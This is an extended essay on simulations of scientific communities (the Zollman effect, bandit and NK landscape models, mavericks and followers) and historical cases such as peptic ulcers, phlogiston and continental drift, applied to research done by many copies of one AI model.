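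The effect grows when scientists collect less data in each round, because short runs of results are more often misleading. It shrinks as communities grow. With a hundred scientists and Zollman's original rates, the complete network succeeds 99.12 percent of the time and takes 20 rounds on average, while the cycle succeeds 100 percent of the time and takes 1,977 rounds. The cycle takes about a hundred times as long to improve the success rate by less than one percentage point, a delay few laboratories would accept.

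So the Zollman effect is real but confined to small groups working on hard problems with little data. It never reversed in these reruns of the first model, but over most of the range it was too small to detect. Zollman's 2007 claim that the order of the three networks was the same "for any setting of the parameters" now looks too strong, at least for differences that would matter to somebody running a laboratory.

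Rosenstock and colleagues also think that cutting communication is a strange remedy where the effect does appear, because good data are already scarce in those cases and each scientist would see even less. Collecting more data before deciding also works, as does having some scientists keep testing a method that looks worse. The 2016 draft calls decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation" because a community would need to know in advance how much better one theory is than the other, which is what it is trying to find out. The published article drops that phrase and says more cautiously that the results should lower our confidence that such effects are common in real communities.

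They think the more general claim survives, that a community does better when it keeps pursuing several options for a while. This held in every model they examined, whatever produced the variety. But it may not hold everywhere, because in at least one later simulation, which made different assumptions about how scientists choose between theories, diversity was associated with success only under specific conditions.

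Zollman acknowledged in his 2007 article that the success rates in his graphs depend on the payoffs he chose, and that connected groups are preferable when speed matters or when the initial estimates are probably close to the truth. He also called two of his assumptions "less innocuous" than the rest, namely that everyone knows the old method's success rate exactly and that the new method has only a few possible rates. In a 2013 survey, which the 2016 draft quotes, he wrote that "a remarkable amount depends on the underlying learning problem". In *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), he included whether more connections help or harm reliable belief in a list of questions with no unequivocal answer.

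These simulations don't settle whether research by AI agents falls in the region where the effect matters. The number of agents suggests it doesn't, since a hundred simulated scientists hardly ever fail. But large training runs and clinical studies are expensive, and a field may get only a handful of them a year, which is much less data than the 1,000 trials each simulated scientist runs per round. A hundred copies of one AI agent are also not much like a hundred of these scientists.

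### When all the scientists are copies

None of these papers simulates identical agents, so what follows is an inference from the 2010 model and not a published result.

Suppose N copies start with the same α and β for each method, and everyone sees all the results. In the first round they have the same estimates, so they all choose the same method. (If the estimates are tied, assume that they break the tie in the same way.) Their individual results differ by luck, but each copy adds all N sets of results to the same starting numbers, and so they all have the same estimates again at the end of the round. The same argument applies to the second round and every later one. If S is the total number of successes, then after one round with n trials per copy, every copy has

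α + S and β + Nn − S

for the method they used, and unchanged numbers for the other. These are exactly the beliefs of one scientist who performed Nn trials. A community of copies that share everything is therefore a single learner with N times the data.

A single learner with a hundred times the data estimates the success rate of its chosen method ten times as precisely, but it learns nothing about a method it does not try. In the lock-in example, a hundred copies with starting estimates of 0.25 for method 1 and 0.75 for method 2 would perform 100,000 trials of method 2 in the first round, confirm that it works 75 percent of the time, and never try method 1, which is better.

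As in the Parkinson's example, isolating the copies does not help, because each would choose method 2 on its own. Rearranging the network, for example into a cycle or a wheel, does not help either, because no copy has produced any results on method 1 to share.

How often copies get stuck depends on their shared starting belief. One way to estimate this rate is to draw the belief as Zollman did, with each α and β random between 0 and 4, and give it to every copy. Both methods actually succeed about half the time, so it matters whether the copies initially expect more or less than that.

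| Starting estimate for the better method | Starting estimate for the worse method | What the copies do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Use only the better method |
| Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Use only the worse method |
| Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Keep whichever they rated higher, since it exceeds their expectations |
| Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Try one, find it disappointing, then try the other |

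Each row has a probability of one quarter. The copies never try the better method in the second row or in half of the cases in the third, so they miss it 37.5 percent of the time (1/4 + 1/8). Adding copies does not reduce this figure. Six of Zollman's scientists, with separately drawn beliefs, would all start on the worse method only once in 64 times.

The contrast is even starker in the first model, where a scientist whose belief in the new method is below one half does not try it, and inquiry ends when nobody tries it. If a hundred copies share one random belief, none of them tries the new method half the time. A hundred scientists with independent beliefs almost always include someone willing to try it, which is partly why they reach the right answer 99 percent of the time even in the complete network. The reassuring result for large communities depends on differences in initial beliefs,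 which additional copies don't provide.

In the 2010 model, reducing communication can help copies only in the last row of the table, where they try both methods anyway. There, copies that don't see one another's results will have different luck and settle on different methods, at least for a time. A sparse network could preserve this variety in the way Zollman described. In the other three rows, the copies behave almost identically whether or not they communicate.

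Assuming a random starting belief probably understates how well a good model would do, since training on the scientific literature should make its initial guesses better than chance. If a model initially favored the better method on 90 percent of questions, a community of its copies would start out right that often without any diversity. But when the model was wrong, every copy would be wrong, and this would happen on the questions where the literature is misleading, which are also the questions where a new discovery would be worth most.

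The derivation is also limited because it assumes that the copies have the same instructions and memories, that evidence about one method has no bearing on the other, and that each copy always uses the method with the higher estimate. Its result depends mostly on the last assumption.

### Copies that explore

The simplest way to relax it is to let each copy try the other method now and then, with a small probability ε. Decision theorists call this strategy ε-greedy.

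Exploration changes the outcome of the lock-in example. Suppose each of a hundred copies independently explores with a probability of 5 percent per round. The chance that at least one tries method 1 in the first round is 99.4 percent, and about five of them will. Even one would be enough, because it should see about 800 successes in 1,000 trials, which raises the shared estimate for method 1 from 0.25 to 0.80. In the second round, nearly all the copies switch to method 1, the better method.

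If the same copies worked in isolation, each would take 20 rounds on average to make the discovery, and after 20 rounds more than a third of them still wouldn't have tried method 1. Sharing is therefore a large advantage for copies that explore, because it lets five of them correct the mistake of the other ninety-five. About 5 percent of the work continues to go to the inferior method even after every copy knows which one that is, but reducing ε over time lowers this share.

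Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman found a similar reversal in their 2016 simulations of eight ε-greedy agents whose starting beliefs differed. When the agents rarely explored, those in the cycle earned more on average than those in the complete network. When they explored often, those in the complete network earned more. Rosenstock and colleagues reproduced the first result with 5 percent exploration and the second with 35 percent, and found that both differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognize. Whether a community should communicate less thus depends on how much its members explore on their own.

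The exploration has to be deliberate and has to continue. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) studies agents who each work for a fixed number of rounds and care only about their own results during that time. Agents with only one round never explore, because they would not be around to benefit. If they have two or more, they may find it worthwhile to try something uncertain early on. But however large the fixed number is, every version of the problem leaves some chance that the community settles on a worse option for good, and on average the total losses from this grow in proportion to time. An AI agent seems to be in much the same position if it starts fresh on a task, explores only as far as that task rewards, and then hands over to the next agent.

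Another problem is that far-sighted agents who choose how much to explore can leave exploration to their neighbors. *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2024) models such agents, who learn from their own and their neighbors' successes. As the number of connections grows, each agent experiments less and the total amount of information in the community falls. Below a certain density of connections, the agents eventually learn everything. Their welfare is highest at an intermediate density, where they still make enough discoveries and news of discoveries spreads reasonably fast.

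This result is compatible with the seemingly opposite one for ε-greedy agents because the two kinds of agent decide differently whether to explore. An ε-greedy agent explores at a fixed rate regardless of what the others do, so connecting it to more colleagues does not reduce its exploration. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's agents explore less when somebody else might do it for them. A laboratory that instructs 5 percent of its copies to work on neglected methods gets a community like the ε-greedy one. If it instead asks each copy to decide whether exploring is worth its while, the copies may behave like Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's agents, and because they reason alike, they may all leave exploring to the others.

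### Keeping variety and creating it

Modelers have found several other ways to make a community settle more slowly, including mild confirmation bias. Scientists who are less likely to accept results that conflict with their beliefs stick with their methods for longer, and in bandit simulations, communities of such scientists find the better option more often than unbiased ones do. Moderate distrust between two groups has a similar effect, and so does secrecy. When one small group reads everybody's results but publishes none of its own, as companies often do, the other scientists have less evidence and take longer to agree. The secretive group benefits from their continued exploration and becomes more accurate than they are.

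Most of these would make poor policy. Nobody would sensibly train scientists to be biased, and strong bias or distrust leaves a community permanently split. Funding bodies could more practically reserve some money for unpopular approaches, or use a weighted lottery that usually picks the favorite but sometimes picks another approach.

In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compare five factors that affect whether a community converges too early: network density, community size, the strength of prior beliefs, adaptive learning methods, and weak ties (loose connections between otherwise separate groups). They conclude that cutting connections is only one way to make a community more accurate. They also find that greater accuracy often takes a lot of resources, and they think anyone applying these models should take this into account.

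Sparse networks, stubbornness, confirmation bias and distrust all slow the loss of existing differences between researchers, but they don't create new ones. Copies with the same starting belief may have no differences to preserve, and enlarging the community adds data without adding new starting beliefs. A hundred copies that are all stubborn about method 2 will just take longer to give it up, and a hundred copies with the same confirmation bias will all discount the same evidence.

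Exploration creates variety, and so does assigning people to approaches. In the lock-in example, it would be enough for a laboratory to instruct one copy to use method 1 for a single round. A harder problem would require more. With true rates of 50.1 and 50 percent, that copy has a 46 percent chance of a misleading first round, and if it then goes back to following its estimates, the others may never hear of the method again. Remedies that preserve variety become useful here, because the assignment has created some. For example, a laboratory might give twenty copies a different direction and also keep them from comparing results with the rest for a while.

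### What scientists tell each other

Scientists in these models share raw counts of successes and failures. Real scientists often share conclusions instead, and AI agents that post summaries to a forum may do the same.

Perfectly rational people can mislead one another when they share their conclusions without the evidence behind them. Zollman illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and then announce which color they think is more common. Suppose you are fourth in line and draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out your draw, and the other two announcements add slight evidence for red. So you say "red" as well, and so does everyone after you. The group may be wrong even though all the draws taken together would have shown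 the right answer. In laboratory experiments, groups largely behave as predicted, although individuals don't reason exactly as the theory says.

Copies could easily avoid this trap by posting their data along with their conclusions. But posting only the data would be a mistake if Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) are right. Their paper, *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, compares two kinds of simulated scientist. A monist has a single set of estimates and adjusts it as evidence comes in. A pluralist considers several rival theories, with a set of estimates under each theory and a separate probability that the theory is correct. Pluralists can therefore tell one another both what a theory predicts and how strongly they favor it.

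The rival theories in the simulations are simplified versions of two eighteenth-century accounts of burning. The phlogiston theory holds that burning material releases a substance and so should get lighter, while the oxygen theory holds that it takes up a gas and should get heavier. In one simulation, sixteen pluralists see material lose mass for 80 rounds and gain mass after that. They come to favor phlogiston, become uncertain after the change, and then move to oxygen. Monists in the same position would only revise their figures for mass, and nothing in their beliefs would correspond to a change of theory.

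In another simulation, eight agents observe only the uptake of gas and eight observe only the change in mass, while the true signal fits the oxygen theory. When the agents share their predictions under each theory but keep their preferences private, the gas observers come to favor phlogiston and the mass observers favor oxygen. When they also share their preferences, both groups favor oxygen. A third simulation has four well-informed agents and twenty who get only faint evidence that anything has changed. The twenty move almost completely to the oxygen theory within the simulation's 600 rounds only when the agents share how strongly they favor each theory.

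Hallgren and colleagues answer the question in their title with a tentative no. Their results don't contradict the marble example, because their agents share a degree of support that reflects all the evidence so far, while each person in the line only names a color. A copy that reported "method 1, 55 percent, based on three studies" would give its colleagues much more information than one that reported only "method 1".

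The paper shows less about premature consensus than its title suggests. Its agents receive evidence in every round whatever they believe, without choosing which experiments to do, and both theories remain available throughout, so a community cannot get stuck the way Zollman's can. Hallgren and colleagues acknowledge this and say the natural next step is to simulate agents that choose their own experiments. They also leave open whether language models can keep rival theories separate, and suggest that a model which combines everything it reads into one account might behave like a monist.

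Copies of an AI researcher could all work on the same theory even if each copy takes several theories seriously. In the Parkinson's example, each copy considers three explanations and assigns them sensible probabilities, yet all the copies start work on the protein. Zollman's myopic scientists also have a separate estimate for each method. Researchers who hold several theories can notice when a rival explains the data better, but someone has to collect data about which the theories make different predictions.

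## Cases from the history of science

In Zollman's simulations, a community can abandon the better of two methods because everyone hears about the same unlucky result. To show how this might happen in practice, he uses the history of research on peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. Many philosophers have repeated the story, but later work on the medical literature of the time casts doubt on its central claim.

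### The ulcer story as Zollman tells it

From about 1875, doctors had two explanations for ulcers, bacteria and excess stomach acid. Both had some support. Before 1900, several researchers had seen spiral bacteria in the stomachs of people or animals, and from 1915 doctors were relieving ulcer symptoms with antacids. In 1954, the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people and found no bacteria living there. He concluded that earlier researchers had seen contamination. In Zollman's account, Palmer's study led most scientists to abandon the bacterial hypothesis, and nobody seriously investigated it again until the late 1970s.

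Palmer had missed the bacteria because he stained his samples with hematoxylin and eosin, dyes that show the structure of tissue well under a microscope but show this bacterium poorly. (Zollman says Palmer used a Gram stain, which has the same drawback.) In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, used a silver stain and saw spiral bacteria. He and Barry Marshall later identified the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, as the main cause of ulcers. Marshall drank a solution of the bacterium, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. He and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

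Zollman doesn't think anyone behaved badly. Palmer's study was large and looked careful, so a doctor who read it had good reason to work on the acid hypothesis. He suggests that medicine might still have done better if fewer people had heard about the study, or if some had been too stubborn to believe it. He adds that having both conditions at once would have been just as bad, because doctors might still be arguing about ulcers today.

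Zollman's simulated scientists are misled by unlucky results, which more trials would correct, but Palmer was misled by his method. Many more studies with the same stain would probably have missed the bacterium too. Adding researchers helps with this kind of error only if some of them use different methods, which is a reason to worry about copies of one AI model that all prefer the same technique.

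### What the journals of the time contain

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether scientists were still working on the bacterial hypothesis when Palmer published. They searched the medical database PubMed for English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcers, and analyzed the 162 relevant ones they could obtain. They used a program to find every word containing "bacter" or "spiroch" (for spirochetes, a kind of spiral bacteria), then read each passage to see what it was about.

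Only four of the 162 papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause of ulcers, and only one discussed the idea in any detail, while 145 contained the string "acid". A broader search of PubMed found ten articles from 1943 to 1953 that mentioned both peptic ulcers and bacteria, and thirteen from the next eleven years. Most of the first ten were about something other than the cause of ulcers. Very few researchers were working on the bacterial hypothesis, so Palmer can hardly have driven them away from it. At most, he reassured the others that they weren't overlooking anything important.

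Radomski and colleagues tentatively suggest several other reasons for the decline. Early supporters of the hypothesis had blamed the wrong bacteria. Edward Rosenow, the best known of them, thought that streptococci spread through the blood from infected teeth and tonsils, and he advised surgeons to remove the infected parts. Other researchers couldn't reproduce his experiments, and by 1940 his theory had lost credibility. Meanwhile, the surgeon Lester Dragstedt had shown that strong acid could cause ulcers by itself. In 1943 he introduced an operation that cut the nerve responsible for acid secretion, and it remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s.

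Many doctors also blamed stress, especially when ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War, and some looked for an "ulcer personality". By about 1950, a common view was that ulcers had several causes at once. Researchers were therefore weighing many factors, whereas the simulated scientists choose between two methods.

On this account, the ulcer case looks more like a problem of shared priors than of shared results. Researchers kept finding bacteria in stomachs before and after Palmer's study, but they generally assumed that a healthy stomach is sterile and that the bacteria were there by accident or had arrived after the ulcer. An AI model trained on those 162 papers would probably have started with the same assumptions, and so would all its copies.

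But this evidence covers only English-language articles in one database, and because it starts in 1943, it can't show when the bacterial hypothesis declined or whether it had ever been popular. News of the failed attempts to repeat Rosenow's work may have put people off bacteria in general, even though the failures showed only that he had the wrong ones. If so, shared results did contribute to the loss of a good hypothesis, but years before Palmer's work.

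### Too much communication, or too little?

Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, draw the opposite lesson from Zollman's. They argue that the hypothesis was still worth pursuing in the 1950s and that information flowed poorly between scientists. Syphilis researchers already routinely used silver stains to find spiral bacteria. In 1940 two American doctors, Freedberg and Barron, had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and stressed the importance of using a silver stain. Palmer cited their paper but used a different stain. Zollman thinks silver would have been an odd choice for stomach tissue, but a reader who knew the 1940 paper could have challenged Palmer's result.

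The case of John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor whom Zollman also discusses, fits this reading. Lykoudis began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, by all reports very successfully. He couldn't get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. He was certainly stubborn enough, but other doctors had little chance to learn from his work.

If the ulcer case doesn't show that too much communication can cause harm, another case might, but Radomski and colleagues doubt that a good one will be easy to find. A community must have pursued a hypothesis and then dropped it even though it was better than its rivals, and it must have done so mainly because misleading results spread widely, rather than because of dogmatism or bias. Communities rarely drop the better hypothesis in this way, since a misleading result usually starts a controversy in which some scientists keep defending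 the better theory. Wide circulation also gives more people a chance to spot the mistake.

Without a historical case, the simulations show only that this kind of harm is possible. In *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, Frey and Šešelja argue that we learn very little about real science from a mere possibility. They borrow a joke from the economist Paul Pfleiderer about a model of drinking that leaves out liver disease, drunk driving and lost jobs, and therefore implies that people should drink during all their waking hours. A model's result is informative only if it still holds under more realistic assumptions, and the Zollman effect disappears in some of the more realistic versions that Frey and Šešelja tested, even when the scientific problem is hard. The comparison with the drinking model is a little unfair, since Rosenstock and colleagues did identify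 conditions under which the effect holds, but it would still be necessary to show that a real community met them.

### Priestley and the last defenders of phlogiston

Kitcher uses two other cases to argue that a community can benefit from members who refuse to give up. The first is the phlogiston theory of burning. Almost every chemist in Europe favored it in 1774, but by 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory had replaced it. The English chemist Joseph Priestley was still defending phlogiston in 1796. Kitcher agrees with Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, that Priestley was probably being unreasonable. But he thinks it was "no bad thing" for chemistry that Priestley and a few others gave the old theory every chance.

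Scholars disagree about how many people resisted Lavoisier's chemistry. Chang (2010), in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, argues that the shift away from phlogiston was slower and less unanimous than historians have tended to assume. He lists eleven people who never gave up phlogiston, eight who were undecided and five later critics of Lavoisier. Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, replies that such a list means little without a total, and that three people on it had died by 1786. He cites figures for France, where 69 authors had publicly accepted Lavoisier's main claims by the end of the 1790s and six were still resisting after 1789.

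A minority of 8 percent is a small loss to a community, but its members can suffer greatly. Priestley spent his last years on a theory that never recovered, and other German chemists all but ostracized two colleagues who held out for it.

It is harder to say what chemistry gained from the holdouts. Some of Lavoisier's claims were wrong, including that all acids contain oxygen. Henry Cavendish, who favored phlogiston, pointed out in 1784 that hydrochloric acid seemed to be an exception. This is the kind of criticism one hopes a minority will provide. But Priestley, the most famous holdout, accepted Lavoisier's account of acids from 1788, when he should have kept disputing it. Humphry Davy, who finally refuted it, was about ten when Lavoisier's textbook appeared, so he had never needed to hold out for phlogiston, though he later toyed with reviving it.

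In a 2012 book that Kusch discusses, Chang went further and argued that chemists had given up phlogiston too soon. He thought they might have understood energy and electricity earlier if they had kept working on it. Kusch is unconvinced, partly because the defenders of phlogiston disagreed about what it was. The leading expert on its links with electricity, Martinus van Marum, had also decided by 1785 that Lavoisier's system suited his research better. Kusch's argument seems stronger, although we can't test what would have happened if chemists had kept working on phlogiston.

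The phlogiston case is a better test of the claim that evidence about an approach comes only from pursuing it, and it shows that the claim is too strong. In 1774 Priestley heated a compound of mercury and collected the gas that Lavoisier later named oxygen. In 1781 Cavendish exploded a mixture of two gases and obtained water, which Lavoisier then explained as a compound of oxygen and hydrogen. Both men interpreted their experiments in terms of phlogiston, but Lavoisier used their results as evidence against it.

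The ulcer case was partly similar. By 1978 researchers had found that acid treatments controlled ulcers without curing them, which gave doctors a reason to look for another cause. But someone still had to use a suitable stain to look for the bacterium.

### Du Toit and continental drift

In Kitcher's other case, the minority was right. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move. Geophysicists in the 1920s and 1930s had apparently rigorous arguments that the forces required would be impossibly large. A few geologists kept developing the theory anyway, most notably Alexander du Toit, who published *Our Wandering Continents* in 1937. American colleagues wrote to praise his courage and tell him they disagreed. Fano and Macchia point out in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* that for decades only a few scientists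 considered drift worth their attention. Plate tectonics, which descends from Wegener's proposal, is now the standard theory in geology.

Kitcher thinks it was better for geology to have a small minority who favored continental drift than to have none. He says that whether the minority should have been larger depends on how good the geophysical arguments against drift were. If a reasonable geologist could have accepted or rejected drift, a more even split would have been better. If the arguments made drift implausible, a small minority was closer to the right number, but then du Toit was making an irrational choice that happened to benefit the community.

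Kitcher doesn't show how much du Toit's work contributed to the theory's eventual success. Much of the evidence that persuaded geologists in the 1960s came from surveys of the ocean floor, which would have taken place without him. He may have made the surveys easier to interpret by working out so much of the theory beforehand, but that is a more modest benefit than rescuing it.

The people who took continental drift seriously had reasons that other geologists lacked. Du Toit worked in South Africa, where many rocks and fossils resemble those of South America. He was also the country's most famous geologist (Master 2020, *A few hours in the Seychelles with Alex du Toit in 1938*), and his reputation probably made it easier to hold an unpopular opinion. *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift* (2007) describes German responses ranging from angry rejection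 by prominent scientists whose own theories were at stake to eager attempts to test the idea. In France, the First World War had killed many geologists and the language barrier slowed the debate.

This variety arose unplanned from differences in training, location and career that copies of an AI model don't have. A laboratory could instruct some copies to defend an unpopular theory, but it would have to decide which theories deserve defenders. It might also withdraw those copies after a few bad results, whereas no one was in a position to reassign du Toit.

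### How much a few cases can prove

The ulcer and drift cases show that scientists sometimes neglect a good approach for decades, even when, as with the silver stain, they already have the means to test it. They don't show how often this happens. Historians know about these approaches because somebody eventually revived them, and they would not know about a good idea that nobody revived. Scientists have also rightly abandoned a great many ideas, such as Rosenow's streptococci, and philosophers have little reason to collect them. Estimating how often communities settle too early would require counts of both the good ideas that nobody revived and the ideas that were rightly abandoned.

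Causes are difficult to establish too, since several things usually change at once. While the bacterial hypothesis was fading, surgeons had a treatment that worked, psychological theories were in fashion and earlier claims about bacteria had failed. A historian can at least check the order of events, which was enough to weaken the case against Palmer. Radomski and colleagues suggest also checking funding applications to see whether any proposals to study bacteria were rejected. They also wanted to count the scientists who cited Palmer, but citation records for 1950 to 1970 are too sparse. Records for more recent episodes are better, so historians may be able to trace which scientists had seen a misleading result before changing direction.

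## Simulations of research as a search for the best solution

A research approach combines many choices, and changing one can make the results worse unless others change too. Bandit models leave this out. Palmer's choice of stain is an example, because a silver stain helps only a researcher who is looking for bacteria, and looking for bacteria achieves little without a suitable stain.

In a landscape model, each point is a research approach, defined by a combination of choices, and its height is the value of the results it would give. Similar approaches are close together. Scientists don't know the heights in advance, so they learn about a point by trying it or by hearing from a colleague who has. A point higher than all its neighbors is a peak. A scientist who improves an approach in small steps will stop at the first peak they reach, which may be far below the highest one.

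### The NK model

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed the NK model in the late 1980s to study how genes work together. An approach consists of N yes-or-no choices, written as a string of zeros and ones. Each choice contributes a number between 0 and 1, which depends on the choice itself and on K others. The score of the whole approach is the average:

score = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N) / N

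Each contribution c_i comes from a table with 2^(K+1) entries, one for every setting of choice i and the K choices that affect it. Modelers usually fill the tables with random numbers.

The search gets harder as K increases. If K is 0, a scientist can improve each choice separately and will always reach the single peak. If K is N − 1, changing one choice alters every contribution, so neighboring points have unrelated scores. A point is then a peak if it scores higher than all N of its neighbors, which has a probability of 1/(N + 1). With 20 choices there are 1,048,576 points and, on average, almost 50,000 peaks. Models of science mostly use intermediate values of K, where similar approaches tend to have similar scores.

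An example with three choices shows how a search gets stuck. Suppose a laboratory that studies Parkinson's disease can keep its mouse cells or switch to human cells, keep its old dye or switch to a new one, and keep running week-long experiments or switch to month-long ones. With K = 1, the value of the cells depends on the dye, the value of the dye depends on the length of the experiment, and the value of the length depends on the cells. For simplicity, each choice contributes 0.6 if it and the choice it depends on are both old, 0.9 if both are new, 0.3 if only the choice it depends on is new, and 0.2 if only the choice itself is new.

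| New choices | Contributions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Any one | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.37 |
| Any two | 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.47 |
| All three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 |

A laboratory that starts with the old design, changes one thing at a time and keeps only improvements will never abandon that design. The best design needs three changes, but making any one of them lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.37, and adding a second raises it only to 0.47.

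It helps a laboratory to start from a design other than the old one. A laboratory that begins with two new choices always ends at 0.90. If it begins with only one new choice, any change it makes next is an improvement, but if it picks that change at random, it returns to the old design one time in three.

### Why well-connected groups can end lower

In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman used the NK model to study how communication affects a group's search. They gave a hundred agents random starting points on landscapes with 20 choices, where each choice's effect on the score depended on five others. In every round, each agent looked at the solutions of the agents it was connected to and copied the best one if it was better than its own. Otherwise it tried changing one choice at random and kept the change if its score rose. The networks ranged from a line, in which agents saw only their immediate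 neighbors, to a complete network, in which every agent saw all the others.

On these hard problems, the complete network had the highest average score early on but the lowest in the end. The line network improved most slowly and finished highest. On a landscape with a single peak, speed does not conflict with the final score, because everyone reaches the same peak and a connected group gets there sooner.

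The three-choice example shows how copying too early can keep a population from finding the best design. Suppose a hundred agents all start with one new choice, which scores 0.37, and each tries a random change. About 33 return to the old design and score 0.60, while about 67 now have two new choices and score 0.47. If everyone now copies the best solution, all hundred adopt the old design and stay there. If they work alone for one more round instead, about 22 of the 67 find the third change and score 0.90, and everyone else can then copy them.

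This resembles the Zollman effect, except that the scores in this model are exact, so no agent ever gets a misleading result. The group goes wrong because an approach that will turn out better looks worse when it is half developed. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts later looked for the same pattern in networked groups of people.

Lazer and Friedman's agents all follow the same rule, as copies of one AI model might, but they start at different points. If a hundred of them started at the same point in a complete network, they would probably test nearly all of that point's 20 neighbors in the first round, and most would then move to the best one. The group would behave much like a single climber who always takes the steepest way up, and it would stop at the first peak it reached.

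Isolation would help more here than it did for copies in a bandit problem. Isolated copies try different random changes and can end up on different peaks, but only peaks they can reach by going uphill from their shared start. A hundred copies that start from the old Parkinson's design stay there whether or not they communicate. This estimate of isolation's benefit is also optimistic, because the simulated agents choose changes at random, while copies of a language model would tend to think of the same changes first.

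### Copying something better instead of the best

Wu (2023), in *Better than Best*, slowed groups down by changing the copying rule rather than the network. She simulated pairs of communities with a hundred agents each. Both communities in a pair had the same landscape, network and starting solutions. In one, agents who copied always took the best solution they could see. In the other, they copied a random neighbor whose solution was better than their own. Between rounds of copying, agents in both communities searched for improvements on their own.

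The "best" community, which copied the best solution, scored higher at first and settled sooner, but the "better" community usually ended with a higher score. Adding connections greatly lowered the final score of the "best" community but hardly affected that of the "better" one. This makes the "better" rule attractive for a laboratory that wants its researchers to read everything. Agents who follow it never move to a worse solution, so they don't have to sacrifice current results to explore.

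The rule is less reliable if agents copy one another in every round. Wu explains this with three starting solutions, A, B and C, in rising order of quality. Someone who works on B can eventually find D, which is better than C, and someone who works on C can find E, which is the best. A community that copies the best solution gathers on C and finds E. A community that copies anything better splits between B and C, and if those on B find D first, those on C may switch to D before anyone reaches E. If agents copy less often, both groups have time to finish. The community that copies anything better outperformed the other in all the settings in which agents copied less often than every round, and in more than 74 percent of settings overall.

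Wu also tested a community that mixed the two kinds of agent, and it ended above the "best" community and below the "better" one. The agents that copied the best solution did well early and still shared in the later gains, so they free-rode on the others. A developer can prevent free-riding by giving every copy of a model the slower "better" rule.

In these simulations, the members of the most successful community therefore all make decisions in the same way but work on different solutions.

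### Mavericks and followers

Variety in how scientists decide was the subject of an earlier and better-known simulation. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, used a grid of 101 by 101 approaches. Most of the grid was flat and worthless, but it had two hills, and scientists started at random places on the flat part. They moved according to one of three rules:

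- Controls ignored everyone else. They walked uphill when they could and occasionally tried a new direction.
- Followers looked at the eight neighboring approaches and preferred ones that somebody had already tried.
- Mavericks preferred neighboring approaches that nobody had tried, and turned back if their results got worse.

Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99 percent of runs, taking 80 rounds on average, while ten followers never found both. Four hundred followers explored only 17 percent of the valuable approaches, but adding ten mavericks raised the community's figure to 28 percent. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks help followers get unstuck. They assumed that mavericks cost more, since a maverick can't borrow colleagues' techniques and equipment, and recommended a community with many followers and a few mavericks.

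Much of this came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) examined the original code in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*. Followers should have moved to an already tried approach only if it was better than their own, but the program also let them move to one that was equally good. On the flat part of the grid, a lone follower therefore stepped back and forth between two points forever, because the point it had just left counted as already tried. The controls had a different error, which made them stand still 98 percent of the time on flat ground.

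| Ten scientists | Both peaks found, original | Both peaks found, corrected | Average rounds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 75% | 121 |

When the rules work as described, mavericks no longer stand out, and they don't help the followers. A hundred followers explored 23 percent of the valuable approaches by themselves and 21 percent when Alexander and colleagues added fifty mavericks. The whole community still explored more with the mavericks, but only because of what the mavericks explored themselves.

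Alexander and colleagues distinguish two things that people call the division of cognitive labor. Scientists can work on different approaches, and they can have different ways of choosing approaches. To show that a community can have the first without the second, they simulated a swarm whose members all follow the same rule. Each steers away from anyone who comes too close, and now and then one on a hill guesses the direction of the peak. A hundred of them found both peaks in 41 rounds on average and explored 99 percent of the valuable approaches within 500 rounds. (A hundred mavericks explored 37 percent, but mavericks stop at a peak and the swarm never stops, so that comparison is unfair to them.)

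This is encouraging for copies of one AI model, which can all reason in the same way and still divide the work if they know what the others are doing and keep their distance. But the swarm began in thirteen groups at random places, which helped it, and copies might not have that advantage.

### How far scientists can see and move

Thoma points out in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* that even Weisberg and Muldoon's original results did not show that a mixture of mavericks and followers was ideal, because communities made up entirely of mavericks did best. She attributes this to followers repeating work that others had already done, which earned nothing in the model, and to everyone being able to see and move only one step at a time.

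She replaced the two types with explorers and extractors, neither of which repeats what others have done. Explorers move as far as they can from earlier work, while extractors choose an untried approach close to the best earlier result. When agents could see and move only one step, all-explorer communities were again ahead of mixed ones for most of the search. After 50 rounds, forty explorers had found 15 percent of the total value, compared with 8 percent for an even mixture.

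Mixed communities did best when the range was three steps or more. At ten steps, extractors could see a distant success and move next to it, and they became more than four times as productive as explorers. Explorers were still useful because they found the hills, which also made the outcome depend less on luck.

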